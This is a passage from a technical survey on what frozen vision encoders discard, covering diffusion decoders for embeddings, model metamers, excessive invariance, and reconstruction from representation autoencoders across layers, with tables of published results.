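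The decoders differ only with encoder Q, so decoder 1 can use colour as P stores it but not as Q does. Exchanging one network at a time can miss this, because someone who tested both decoders only on P would find them equally good and might then trust decoder 1 on Q.

As with RCDM's nine decoders, "the same decoder" here means the same architecture, training images and training length, but different weights. Li and colleagues could keep the same weights only because they retrained CLIP's encoder to suit the decoder.

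Training is also partly random, so a difference between two networks may be an accident of one run. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which studies image classifiers in scientific fields, builds this into its measure of memorisation. For a photograph x with label y, the score is

P(correct | trained with x) − P(correct | trained without x),

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. Retraining without each photograph in turn would take too long, so the study removes only the hardest 5% of training examples, which are the most likely to be memorised. The déjà vu test has one run on each side and can't estimate these probabilities for a single photograph.

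A modest design might use two training methods, two separate sets of photographs and three runs of each combination, which makes 12 encoders. With two kinds of decoder and two runs of each, it would need 48 diffusion models. Each source of variation would then have its own comparison:

| Possible source | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The encoder's training method | Encoders trained by different methods on the same photographs |
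| The encoder's memory | Photographs that one encoder trained on and the other did not |
| The decoder's ability to use h | Different decoders for the same encoder |
| The decoder's expectations about pictures | The original photograph's embedding against another photograph's |
| Accidents of training | Repeated runs with everything else fixed |

Much of this could be done at 64×64 pixels, where diffusion models take less compute to train. If every decoder loses the colour, even a complete grid would not show whether the encoder still responds to it. Testing that would require recolouring the car and checking whether the embedding changes.

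## Model metamers: images that match for the encoder but look different to people

A diffusion decoder learns from photographs, so its samples look like photographs. The preimage of an embedding also contains images that look nothing like photographs, and these can reveal invariances that don't appear in the decoder's samples. Researchers study them as metamers, a term from colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because the eye responds to both in the same way. Similarly, metamers for a network are different inputs that produce the same internal values.

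An encoder has far more metamers than a set of samples suggests. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 numbers. If the encoder reduces these to 1,024, there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change to the picture leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, measured this for ImageBind, a model built on a version of CLIP. Random changes in these directions moved the embedding about ten thousand times less than changes chosen to move it. Familiar variations, such as a different pose or lawn, can account for only a few of these directions.

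### Pictures made from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people recognise a network's metamers. They took 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. For each photograph they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

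‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of the network's internal values for the photograph at one chosen layer, and A′ is the list for the changing picture. This resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search, but without the penalty that keeps pictures natural. Feather and colleagues left the penalty out so that only the network would constrain the result.

Each layer of these networks depends only on earlier ones, so two pictures that match at one layer also match at all later layers. The match is never exact, so the researchers kept a picture only if it matched the photograph better than random pairs of training pictures match each other on three measures, and if the network put both in the same category.

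People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. They named ordinary photographs correctly roughly 89% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Metamers from the first layers looked much like the originals and were easy to recognise. In all ten standard networks tested, recognition fell at deeper layers and was close to guessing at the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

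The four self-supervised networks that Feather and colleagues tested (SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo v2 and IPCL) were hardly better. Some of their metamers from intermediate layers were easier to recognise than those of comparable supervised networks, but those from late layers were again mostly unrecognisable. The lowest scores came from the last stage tested, a linear classifier on top of the backbone, so they reflect class predictions rather than h. But people also did poorly on metamers from the late backbone layers. Training a network to ignore crops and colour changes, which people also ignore when they name an object, evidently doesn't prevent it from ignoring many other changes that people notice.

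Training on stylised pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either. Adversarial training adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training pictures and teaches the network to still give the original label. It made metamers easier to recognise in every version tested, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Random changes of the same size did not help.

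Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late metamers, so many of these invariances are specific to one trained network. If so, pictures that match several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by switching between networks every ten steps of the search. Late metamers of a single convolutional network or a single vision transformer were still unrecognisable, but those matched to four convolutional networks were recognisable. Groups of ordinary transformers did not give the same improvement. The study mostly used other networks to judge whether images were recognisable, though Feather and colleagues had found that such networks' answers closely track people's.

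The search doesn't sample metamers evenly, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of a preimage people would recognise. The results do show that unrecognisable members exist and are easy to find. Passing the test would mean less than failing it, because an encoder that copied the pixels would pass.

### One picture's appearance with another's scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made metamers that show a recognisable but different object rather than noise. They call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when a picture changes in a way that matters for the task.

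They built an image classifier F that is one-to-one and can run backwards. Its output has two parts. The first, z_s, contains the class scores (1,000 of them for ImageNet), and the second, z_n, contains everything else about the picture. Only z_s determines the predicted class. To make a metamer, they took z_s from a picture A and z_n from a picture B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

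The new picture has exactly A's class scores, but it looks like B. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG19's 28.7% but higher than a ResNet-50's 24.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues also found approximate versions of the same result for an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for pictures with matching scores.

They trace the problem to the training loss. A classifier's loss falls as its scores predict the label better, but once a few features predict it well, using the others lowers the loss only slightly. The unused information was still in the network, since a second classifier given only z_n predicted the class even more accurately than the original scores did.

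This result is about class scores, which are a much narrower summary than a backbone's embedding. The same network has no invariances if we take its whole output as the embedding. The result therefore doesn't show that SimCLR's or DINO's backbone is equally easy to fool.

It does show that an image can look natural and still be very unlikely given its scores. Suppose A is a truck and B is a cat. The mixed picture looks like a cat, and a person might accept it as a photograph. But real photographs of cats hardly ever get a truck's exact scores, so a decoder that samples from p(x|z_s) would practically never generate it. Its samples would all show trucks, and we would conclude that the scores distinguish trucks from cats as reliably as people do.

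### How a natural look hides the difference

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much the choice of search affects such conclusions. They reconstructed 100 pictures per network in three ways: with no constraint, with penalties and other devices that favour natural-looking pictures, and with a term that pushes the result to look unlike the original. They then used LPIPS, a distance computed from network features and tuned to people's judgements of similarity, to check whether each result was closer to the original or to the noise the search started from.

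| Network and training | No constraint | Natural-looking | Pushed away from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial | 63% | 79% | 0% |

Each entry is the percentage of results closer to the original. For networks with ordinary training, adding the natural-looking constraint raised the score from 0% to between 16% and 21%. The networks had not changed, so this apparent agreement with people came from the constraint. The effect was less consistent for adversarially trained networks, and the scores varied greatly between versions of LPIPS.

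People also judged the unconstrained images, matching 5% of them to the original for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 99.5% for the adversarially trained one. LPIPS therefore ranks the two models correctly but underestimates how well the second model's images match the originals. The last column is biased downwards because the search maximised the same kind of distance used to compute the score.

Nanda and colleagues also found an effect of training method that did not appear in the comparison by Feather and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR with adversarial alterations added to its usual augmentations gave the best agreement in the early and middle parts of training, better than the best supervised network. SimCLR's usual augmentations gave no comparable benefit to networks trained with ordinary supervision.

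Feather and colleagues ran a similar check on AlexNet with Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties. People recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than ordinary photographs. The metamers also tended to match the network's internal values less well, so the penalties traded some accuracy in the match for a more natural look.

A diffusion decoder favours natural pictures much more strongly than a smoothness penalty does, so it should hide more of the unnatural images that match an embedding. If twenty samples from one embedding all show dogs, we learn that photographs with that embedding usually show dogs, but not that an image must contain anything a person would call a dog to produce it. The samples look natural because of the decoder's training, and they would look natural even if nearly all images with that embedding looked like noise.

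### Scenes that people accept as the same

In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) used MetamerGen, a diffusion decoder for DINOv2 features, to generate scenes that people might mistake for one they had just seen. Here, a metamer is an image that people judge to be the same as the one they saw, whether or not the two have the same embedding.

MetamerGen's design imitates human vision, which is detailed only where we are looking and blurred elsewhere. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 32×32 grid and gives each of the 1,024 regions a vector. MetamerGen receives the vectors of the regions a person looked at, taken from the sharp picture, and the vectors of all regions of a blurred copy. Two small networks compress each set into 32 vectors, and these guide the image generator Stable Diffusion, which receives an empty caption. The researchers trained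 the added parts on about 118,000 photographs from COCO.

In the main experiment, 45 people viewed 300 scenes while a camera tracked their eyes. Each scene disappeared after the person had looked at one, two, three, five or ten places. During a five-second pause, MetamerGen generated a new version from those places. The person then saw either the original or the new version for 0.2 seconds and answered "same" or "different".

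People answered "same" to 29.4% of the generated scenes. For 12 other people, the system used randomly chosen places instead of the places they had looked at, and the rate was 27.7%. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that using a viewer's own gaze produces more metamers.

A further experiment with ten people separated the two sources of information:

| Features given to the decoder | Judged "same" |
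|---|---|
| Looked-at regions and blurred scene | 54.5% |
| Blurred scene only | 45.8% |
| Looked-at regions only | 8.4% |

The blurred scene contributes most, presumably because it fixes the overall layout. The same full system scored 54.5% here but 29.4% in the main experiment. Raina and colleagues suggest that the poor pictures made only from the regions people had looked at lowered people's standard for "same". The rates are therefore useful for comparing conditions within one experiment, but we can't treat them as a fixed property of the generated pictures.

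Similarity in meaning predicted people's answers, while similarity in pixels made no difference. The best single predictor was DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Even so, a model that combined eight measures explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

These results reveal little about what DINOv2 itself discards. The system withholds most of the sharp features by design, so a scene judged "different" may differ in something that DINOv2 encoded but the decoder never received. Even when the decoder received the features of every region, it did not reproduce the original exactly. Raina and colleagues attribute this to information missing from DINOv2's features and to randomness in sampling. The compression from 1,024 vectors to 32 is another possible cause.

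They also trained a version of MetamerGen on CLIP's features. When the only input was the blurred scene, reducing the blur clearly improved the realism of the DINOv2 version's images, as measured by FID, but barely improved the CLIP version's. In one example, the DINOv2 version kept an aeroplane's size and position at every level of blur, but the CLIP version did not. When the input was only the regions a viewer had looked at, both versions' images came closer to the original as the number of regions grew. The DINOv2 version's images were closer, by the widest margin when there were few regions.

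Raina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's regional features hold less information about the layout of a scene. This is plausible because CLIP's training compares whole pictures with captions. But each encoder had only one kind of decoder, and that decoder may have been worse at using CLIP's features. The CLIP version also trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for the main system. No people judged the CLIP version's pictures, so the comparison can't show which encoder's features yield more human metamers.

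### When natural images are enough

Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the main argument for ignoring unnatural metamers when they restricted their own reconstructions to natural-looking pictures. They argued that training determines a network's behaviour on natural images but leaves it largely unspecified on other images. They also pointed out that the finely tuned noise that fools networks is very unlikely to occur in nature. An encoder that sorts holiday photographs will never receive most of its metamers, so its response to them has no practical effect.

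I find no conflict between this argument and the metamer experiments.

Feather and colleagues note that networks trained to recognise objects often match people's judgements of natural pictures, and that the large differences appear on other kinds of images. Samples from p(x|h) are the right evidence for which real photographs a search engine will confuse, and noise-like metamers would be a distraction.

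The argument fails when someone chooses the input to cause a mistake. Salman and colleagues started from an ordinary photograph and changed its pixels to minimise the distance between its embedding and that of an unrelated target picture. The changes were too small to see, but they made the two embeddings almost identical. ImageBind then classified altered pictures of a church, golf carts and a strawberry the same way as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a kind of fish. The method worked on every picture they tried, and on several other vision transformers. Because the method targets the embedding, the mistake carries over to every system that relies on that embedding.

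*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024) applies the same reasoning to navigation, where a system would treat any image with a stop sign's embedding as a stop sign. Drawing more samples from that embedding would not expose the danger, because a good decoder would generate stop signs every time, just as RCDM generated only lions from the embedding of an attacked dog image. An attacker needs only one image that has the embedding but doesn't show a stop sign, however improbable that image is among natural photographs.

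*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small alterations can become more vulnerable to changes that alter what a picture shows but not the network's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people judged pictures changed in this way, and the more robust networks tended to agree with them less often. The finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise comes from a different test, so it need not conflict with these results. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every picture within a small distance of the original, including the few in which the right answer has changed, whereas metamers made from noise can lie at any distance.

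Unnatural metamers also matter for claims about human vision, since a network that responds the same way to noise and a picture of a dog is a poor model of how people see. And they matter whenever a program optimises images against an embedding, as the steered decoder does, because the search can produce unnatural images even when nobody is attacking the encoder.

Natural images may also change without an attacker or an optimiser. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position identified the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these pictures, but when the researchers removed the pixel, its error rate rose to 74%. An encoder that uses only the pixel ignores the digit's shape, yet a diffusion decoder trained on the same pictures would still draw the correct digit in every sample, because the pixel's position always matches the digit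 in its training data.

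## Newer decoders for pooled vectors and patch features

RCDM's decoder received one vector per picture, from the end of the backbone or from the projector. Image generators have since improved, and several groups now decode patch features or earlier layers instead. The encoders are still frozen, but these reconstructions keep much that samples from pooled vectors lose. Some of the information that seemed discarded was therefore still in the network, either in a layer that nobody had decoded or in a form that weaker decoders could not use.

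### Better generators for a single vector

In *Self-conditioned Image Generation via Generating Representations*, Li, Katabi and He (2023) generate pictures in two stages, a method they call RCG. They first train a small diffusion model to turn noise into vectors like the 256-number projector outputs of MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder. For the second model, which turns each vector into a picture, they tried two diffusion models and MAGE. MAGE starts with every piece of the picture hidden and fills the pieces in over 20 steps. It also makes random choices, so one vector can give many pictures.

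With MAGE, RCG reached an FID of 3.56 on ImageNet, compared with 19.0 for RCDM. When Li, Katabi and He decoded vectors from real photographs and changed only the random seed, the images kept the general content of the original but differed in their details. RCDM's projector samples varied in the same way, so that variation was probably not due only to its older generator.

They also varied the length of the projector's output. FID was 9.14 with 32 numbers, 5.07 with 256 and 6.10 with 768. They attribute this to short vectors losing information about the picture and long ones being harder to generate, so the vector with the best FID isn't necessarily the most informative. Decoding vectors from real photographs removes the second effect and improved FID from 5.07 to 4.37 with 256 numbers.

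The model that generates vectors could also help with experiments on altered embeddings, such as RCDM's masked dimensions. A researcher could use its denoising errors to estimate how probable an altered vector is, and reject vectors that fall outside the range of real embeddings.

In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) altered embeddings to control what a decoder draws. They trained two diffusion decoders on 768-dimensional DINO vectors, one for photographs of churches and one for CelebA faces. To give a face an attribute such as blonde hair, they averaged the embeddings of all faces with that label and added the average to the face's embedding. Adding baldness this way could also change a woman's face into a man's, because most bald people in CelebA are men.

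This can happen even if the encoder stores baldness and sex separately. The average for bald faces includes other traits that bald people in CelebA tend to share, as well as traits that all faces share. Subtracting the average for men with hair from the average for bald men would remove most of these shared traits. If the sex still changed, the encoder or the decoder would be the likely cause.

Karthikeyan and colleagues also moved embeddings along their principal components, which needs no labels. The third component changed the size of the forehead, the sixth the colour of the background and the ninth the length of the hair. These are preliminary results from a few faces, but they suggest that DINO's vector carries some information about backgrounds. The church decoder still produced clean pictures when the researchers added strong random noise to the embedding. Similarly, RCDM had produced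 recognisable pictures from points between two embeddings.

### From one vector to a grid

For a 224×224 photograph, the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 produces a 7×7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, or 100,352 in all. Averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers, and rearranging the 49 cells doesn't change the average. A decoder given the average can recover the arrangement only through clues within the cells.

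FeatInv, Neukirch and colleagues' decoder, receives the whole grid. It uses a frozen copy of MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion for 256×256 pictures. A second network, a ControlNet, contains trainable copies of MiniSD's blocks and adds their outputs to those of the originals. The connecting layers start with zero weights, so training begins from an unaltered MiniSD. Interpolation stretches the 7×7 grid to 32×32, and a small convolutional network converts each cell to the 320 numbers that MiniSD uses internally. Every picture has the same text prompt, which describes only a detailed, professional image.

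FeatInv starts from random noise, so it can generate different images from the same features. MetamerGen can also do this. The table gives FeatInv's results for three classifiers. Similarity is the median cosine similarity between matching cells of the original and re-encoded feature grids.

| Encoder and input network | Similarity | Same top prediction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, convolutional | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
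| ConvNeXt, convolutional | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2, convolutional | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| SwinV2, attention | 0.37 | 55% | 22.7 |

Pictures made from ConvNeXt's and SwinV2's features closely matched the colours and fine details of the originals. Those made from ResNet-50's features usually had the right content and layout, but less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the features themselves.

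The last row of the table makes that less certain. In this version, an attention-based network replaced the small convolutional network that feeds the grid into the ControlNet. SwinV2's features were unchanged, but similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37, slightly below the ResNet-50's score. This one change to the decoder therefore had a larger effect than switching from an older encoder to a modern one. The convolutional design may suit ConvNeXt's features better than the ResNet-50's.

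Agreement on the top prediction also doesn't require information about a particular photograph's colours or layout. When MiniSD received only the name of a class and its broader category, the ResNet-50 recognised the class in 68% of the pictures, compared with 63% of those made from the ResNet-50's features.

Guidance complicates the comparison between grids and averages. For each decoder, Neukirch and colleagues chose the guidance strength that gave the best FID, 1.75 for grids and 8 for averages. At lower strengths, the pictures made from averages did not look natural. Strong guidance usually reduces variety, so samples from the two decoders can't show how much variety averaging itself adds.

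### Autoencoders with a frozen encoder

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used diffusion to generate the patch features of a frozen encoder instead of the compressed autoencoder code that Stable Diffusion generates. DINOv2-B, a mid-sized DINOv2 model, gives 256 vectors of 768 numbers, as many numbers as a 256×256 colour picture contains, so the size of the features doesn't force them to lose information.

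In a representation autoencoder (RAE), a diffusion model generates features from noise and a class label, and a separate decoder turns them into a picture. The decoder has no random input, so the same features always produce the same picture, and pictures vary only because the diffusion model generates new features for each one. An RAE therefore can't show which attributes vary when the embedding is fixed.

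Its decoder also does not show uncertainty as blur, unlike Dosovitskiy and Brox's, because part of its training loss is adversarial and penalises blurry pictures. If the features leave an object's colour open, the decoder will tend to produce one plausible colour, with no sign that the colour is uncertain.

Zheng and colleagues measured reconstruction with rFID, the FID between a set of photographs and their reconstructions. rFID was 0.49 for DINOv2-B, 0.53 for the caption-trained SigLIP2 and 0.16 for a masked autoencoder, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder. Larger decoders improved rFID from 0.58 to 0.49 with the same DINOv2 features. The researchers concluded that frozen encoders retain enough low-level detail for good reconstruction.

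rFID compares the whole set of photographs with the whole set of reconstructions, not each photograph with its own reconstruction. If a decoder turned some grey hats red and as many red hats grey, the score would hardly change. A good rFID shows that the reconstructions look realistic as a set, but it is weak evidence that the features specify the colour of a particular hat.

The decoder's training can also hide detail that the features contain. The diffusion model generates slightly inaccurate features, so Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the features while training the decoder. This improved the FID of generated pictures from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened reconstruction FID (rFID) from 0.49 to 0.57. They attribute the worse rFID to the noise removing fine details. An attribute that changes the features less than the noise does will be hard for such a decoder to use.

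*Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SVG, which combines the patch features of a small frozen DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, with extra channels from a second, trainable "residual encoder". With DINOv3 features alone, reconstructions lost colour and fine detail, and the extra channels restored much of both. The decoder is again deterministic.

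This shows that the decoder could draw the right colours when it received them in a convenient form, but not whether DINOv3's features lacked the colours or stored them in a form the decoder could not easily use. Shi, Wang and colleagues also found that the decoder relied too much on the residual encoder unless they matched the scale of that encoder's output to DINOv3's. A decoder given two sources of information can underuse one of them, so its images don't reliably show what either source contains.

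### Losses in decibels

For reconstructions of particular photographs, researchers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE).

M is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the original and the reconstruction. Each 10 dB increase means a tenfold decrease in MSE. The table's right-hand column converts each score to a typical error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

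| Features given to the decoder | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L, layer 7 | 30.25 dB | 8 |
| DINOv3-L, average of 23 layers | 27.04 dB | 11 |
| Small DINOv3 with residual encoder | 24.25 dB | 16 |
| DINOv3-L, layer 23 | 19.87 dB | 26 |
| Small DINOv3, last layer | 18.82 dB | 29 |
| DINOv2-B, last layer | 18.09 dB | 32 |

The first, fourth and last rows come from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation as Reverse Encoding*. They trained decoders with 89 million parameters for layers 7 and 23 of DINOv3-L, a large DINOv3 whose layers they numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last. The squared error was about 11 times as large for layer 23 as for layer 7, even though they had first compressed the layer-7 features to an eighth of their original size. In an example from DINOv2-B, an RAE decoder with 415 million parameters turned a grey Christmas hat red.

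PSNR has a drawback for judging decoders that produce varied samples. Suppose a perfect decoder samples from p(x|h). The original photograph x and the sample x̃ are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so

E‖x − x̃‖² = 2 · E‖x − E[x|h]‖².

The right-hand side is twice the error of a decoder that outputs the average picture, E[x|h]. The perfect sampler's PSNR is therefore 3 dB lower than that of the blurry average. An adversarial loss can lower PSNR in a similar way, because it trains the decoder to produce a sharp guess rather than the average.

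No decoder can have a smaller squared error than the average of the images that share the same features, so the best achievable score depends only on what the features leave undetermined. A real decoder may fall well short of it, so the table's 19.87 dB for layer 23 gives only an upper limit on the loss in the encoder.

### Encoder loss or decoder loss

Each layer of DINOv3-L is computed only from the layer before, so layer 23 can't contain any information about the picture that layer 7 lacks. Layer 23 could contain just as much information in a more complicated form. Its decoder would then have to undo sixteen more blocks of processing than the decoder for layer 7, with the same number of parameters.

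Shi, Yang and colleagues measured how much of this processing a simple method can undo. Using 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they fitted a linear map that predicts each patch's layer-7 features from its layer-23 features. The map explained 57.4% of the variance, while the class of the photograph alone explained only 4.2%, so layer 23 retains far more about appearance than the class. A nonlinear map might recover some of the remaining 42.6%, so at most that much of the variance is lost. However, this figure does not measure how much visible detail is lost, because a small part of the variance could hold the colour of a hat.

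They also found that the loss is gradual. In a smaller DINOv3, reconstruction fell from 30.19 dB at layer 1 to 28.32 at layer 3 and 25.48 at layer 5. Later layers seem to make meaning easier to extract while making appearance harder to extract. In DINOv3-L, a linear classifier on averaged features identified the class correctly 23.2% of the time at layer 7 and 77.7% at layer 23.

Combining layers gives the decoder access to both. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summed the features of an encoder's last several layers, which greatly improved reconstruction without changing the encoder. *Beyond the Last Layer* (2026) uses a trained combination of layers instead, which improved rFID from 0.47 to 0.29 and restored textures and colours that reconstructions from the last layer tend to lose.

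*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that such measurements also depend on the decoder. They averaged 23 layers of DINOv3-L and reached 27.04 dB, about 4.5 dB more than with the last seven. Leaving a single shallow layer out of the average lowered the result by up to 3 dB, which might suggest that this layer held a lot of information that the other layers lacked.

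Du and colleagues then trained another decoder on averages of randomly chosen layers. With this decoder, leaving out a shallow layer reduced reconstruction quality by less than 0.5 dB. The encoder and the omitted layer were the same in both tests, so most of the earlier 3 dB loss arose because the first decoder had not been trained on incomplete averages. The shallow layers still contributed most to reconstruction when they averaged each layer's contribution over many subsets.

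The new decoder also improved images made from generated features. Du and colleagues kept the same 50,000 sets of features and changed only the decoder, which lowered FID without guidance from 3.01 to 2.21. The generated features had contained sharper structure than the first decoder could reproduce.

Some of the loss depends on the encoder. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained decoders on several encoders for five epochs each. The decoder for a masked autoencoder reached 25.04 dB, compared with 20.09 dB for SigLIP2 and 18.10 dB for DINOv2. The decoders could evidently reproduce pixels well from suitable features. However, the DINOv2 they tested was much smaller than the other two encoders, and training for only five epochs may favour encoders whose features are easy to decode.

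The red hat is harder to explain. Christmas hats are usually red, so a decoder that can't determine the colour would probably produce a red one. DINOv2's last layer may not encode the colour, or the decoder may have failed to use it, as RCDM did with Cityscapes masks until Bordes and colleagues trained it on masks. A single deterministic picture can't distinguish these explanations. A linear probe trained to classify hat colours would be a simple first test.

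RevFlow, the generator that Shi, Yang and colleagues built from these layers, could provide another. It generates layer-23 features from a class label, then layer-7 features from those, and then turns the layer-7 features into pixels with a deterministic decoder. The middle step is a diffusion model, so it can produce different layer-7 features from the same layer-23 features. One could take the layer-23 features of a photograph of a grey hat, run this step 59 times and decode each result. If the hats came out in several colours, then either layer 23 doesn't specify the colour or the middle step doesn't use that information. If they were all grey, layer 23 probably encodes the colour. The test should use no guidance and should set to zero the noise that RevFlow normally adds to the layer-23 features.

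### Viewing direction in frozen encoders

Probes of individual layers can find attributes without generating images. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tested whether frozen encoders record the direction from which a camera views a scene. Each computer-generated scene contained a red and a blue sphere. As the camera moved, its focal length and aim changed to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels. The probe therefore had to use perspective, shading and shadows rather than the spheres' positions in the image.

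Ding averaged the patch features over a small square on each sphere and trained a linear map to predict the viewing direction. A middle layer worked best in each of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. On new scenes with familiar camera paths, the average error was 2.6° for DINOv2, 2.7° for CLIP and 3.0° for SigLIP, compared with 90° for guessing.

A small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did almost as well, with an error of 3.6°. At camera positions far from those used in training, its error rose to 63°, while the errors for the three encoders stayed between 6.8° and 8.0°. The encoders' features therefore contain more than these measurements, or contain them in a form that generalizes better to new positions.

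These results could be consistent with the un²CLIP experiment, in which pictures decoded from CLIP's original embeddings often lost an object's orientation. That decoder received one final vector for the whole picture, while Ding used patches from CLIP's middle layers, chosen by their known positions. CLIP could record the viewing direction halfway through the network and then lose it, or make it hard to read, by the end. Running the same probe on CLIP's final vector would show which of these happened.

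The probes also worked less well on more realistic pictures. With spheres, the difference between the two objects' features traced a rough circle as the camera moved, which lay in the same plane for every scene. With scanned household objects, no encoder had a single plane that fit all scenes. Maps fitted to a single scene were still accurate to within a few degrees at familiar camera positions. A diffusion decoder uses the same weights for all objects, so it may fail to draw the right viewpoint even when every object's features contain it.

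Finding an attribute in a network's features also doesn't mean changing it there will change the picture. Ding found the viewing direction in PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion model, and altered the corresponding features during generation. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7° when the requested rotation was 90° or 180°. Part of an embedding may therefore contain an attribute even if altering that part leaves a decoder's pictures unchanged.

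### Which layer, which pooling, which decoder

If a decoder recovers a hat's colour from averaged last-layer features, the colour must also be in the full grid and in every earlier layer that the grid was computed from. If the decoder fails, the colour may still be in the average, the grid or an earlier layer. Researchers who report that an encoder "discards" colour should therefore name the layer, the pooling method and the decoder they used.

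The right choice of features to decode depends on how people use the encoder. A search engine that compares pooled vectors from the last layer can't use colour information that survives only in layer 7. But if a system reads patch features from several layers, samples decoded from the pooled vector would greatly exaggerate how much colour information it loses.
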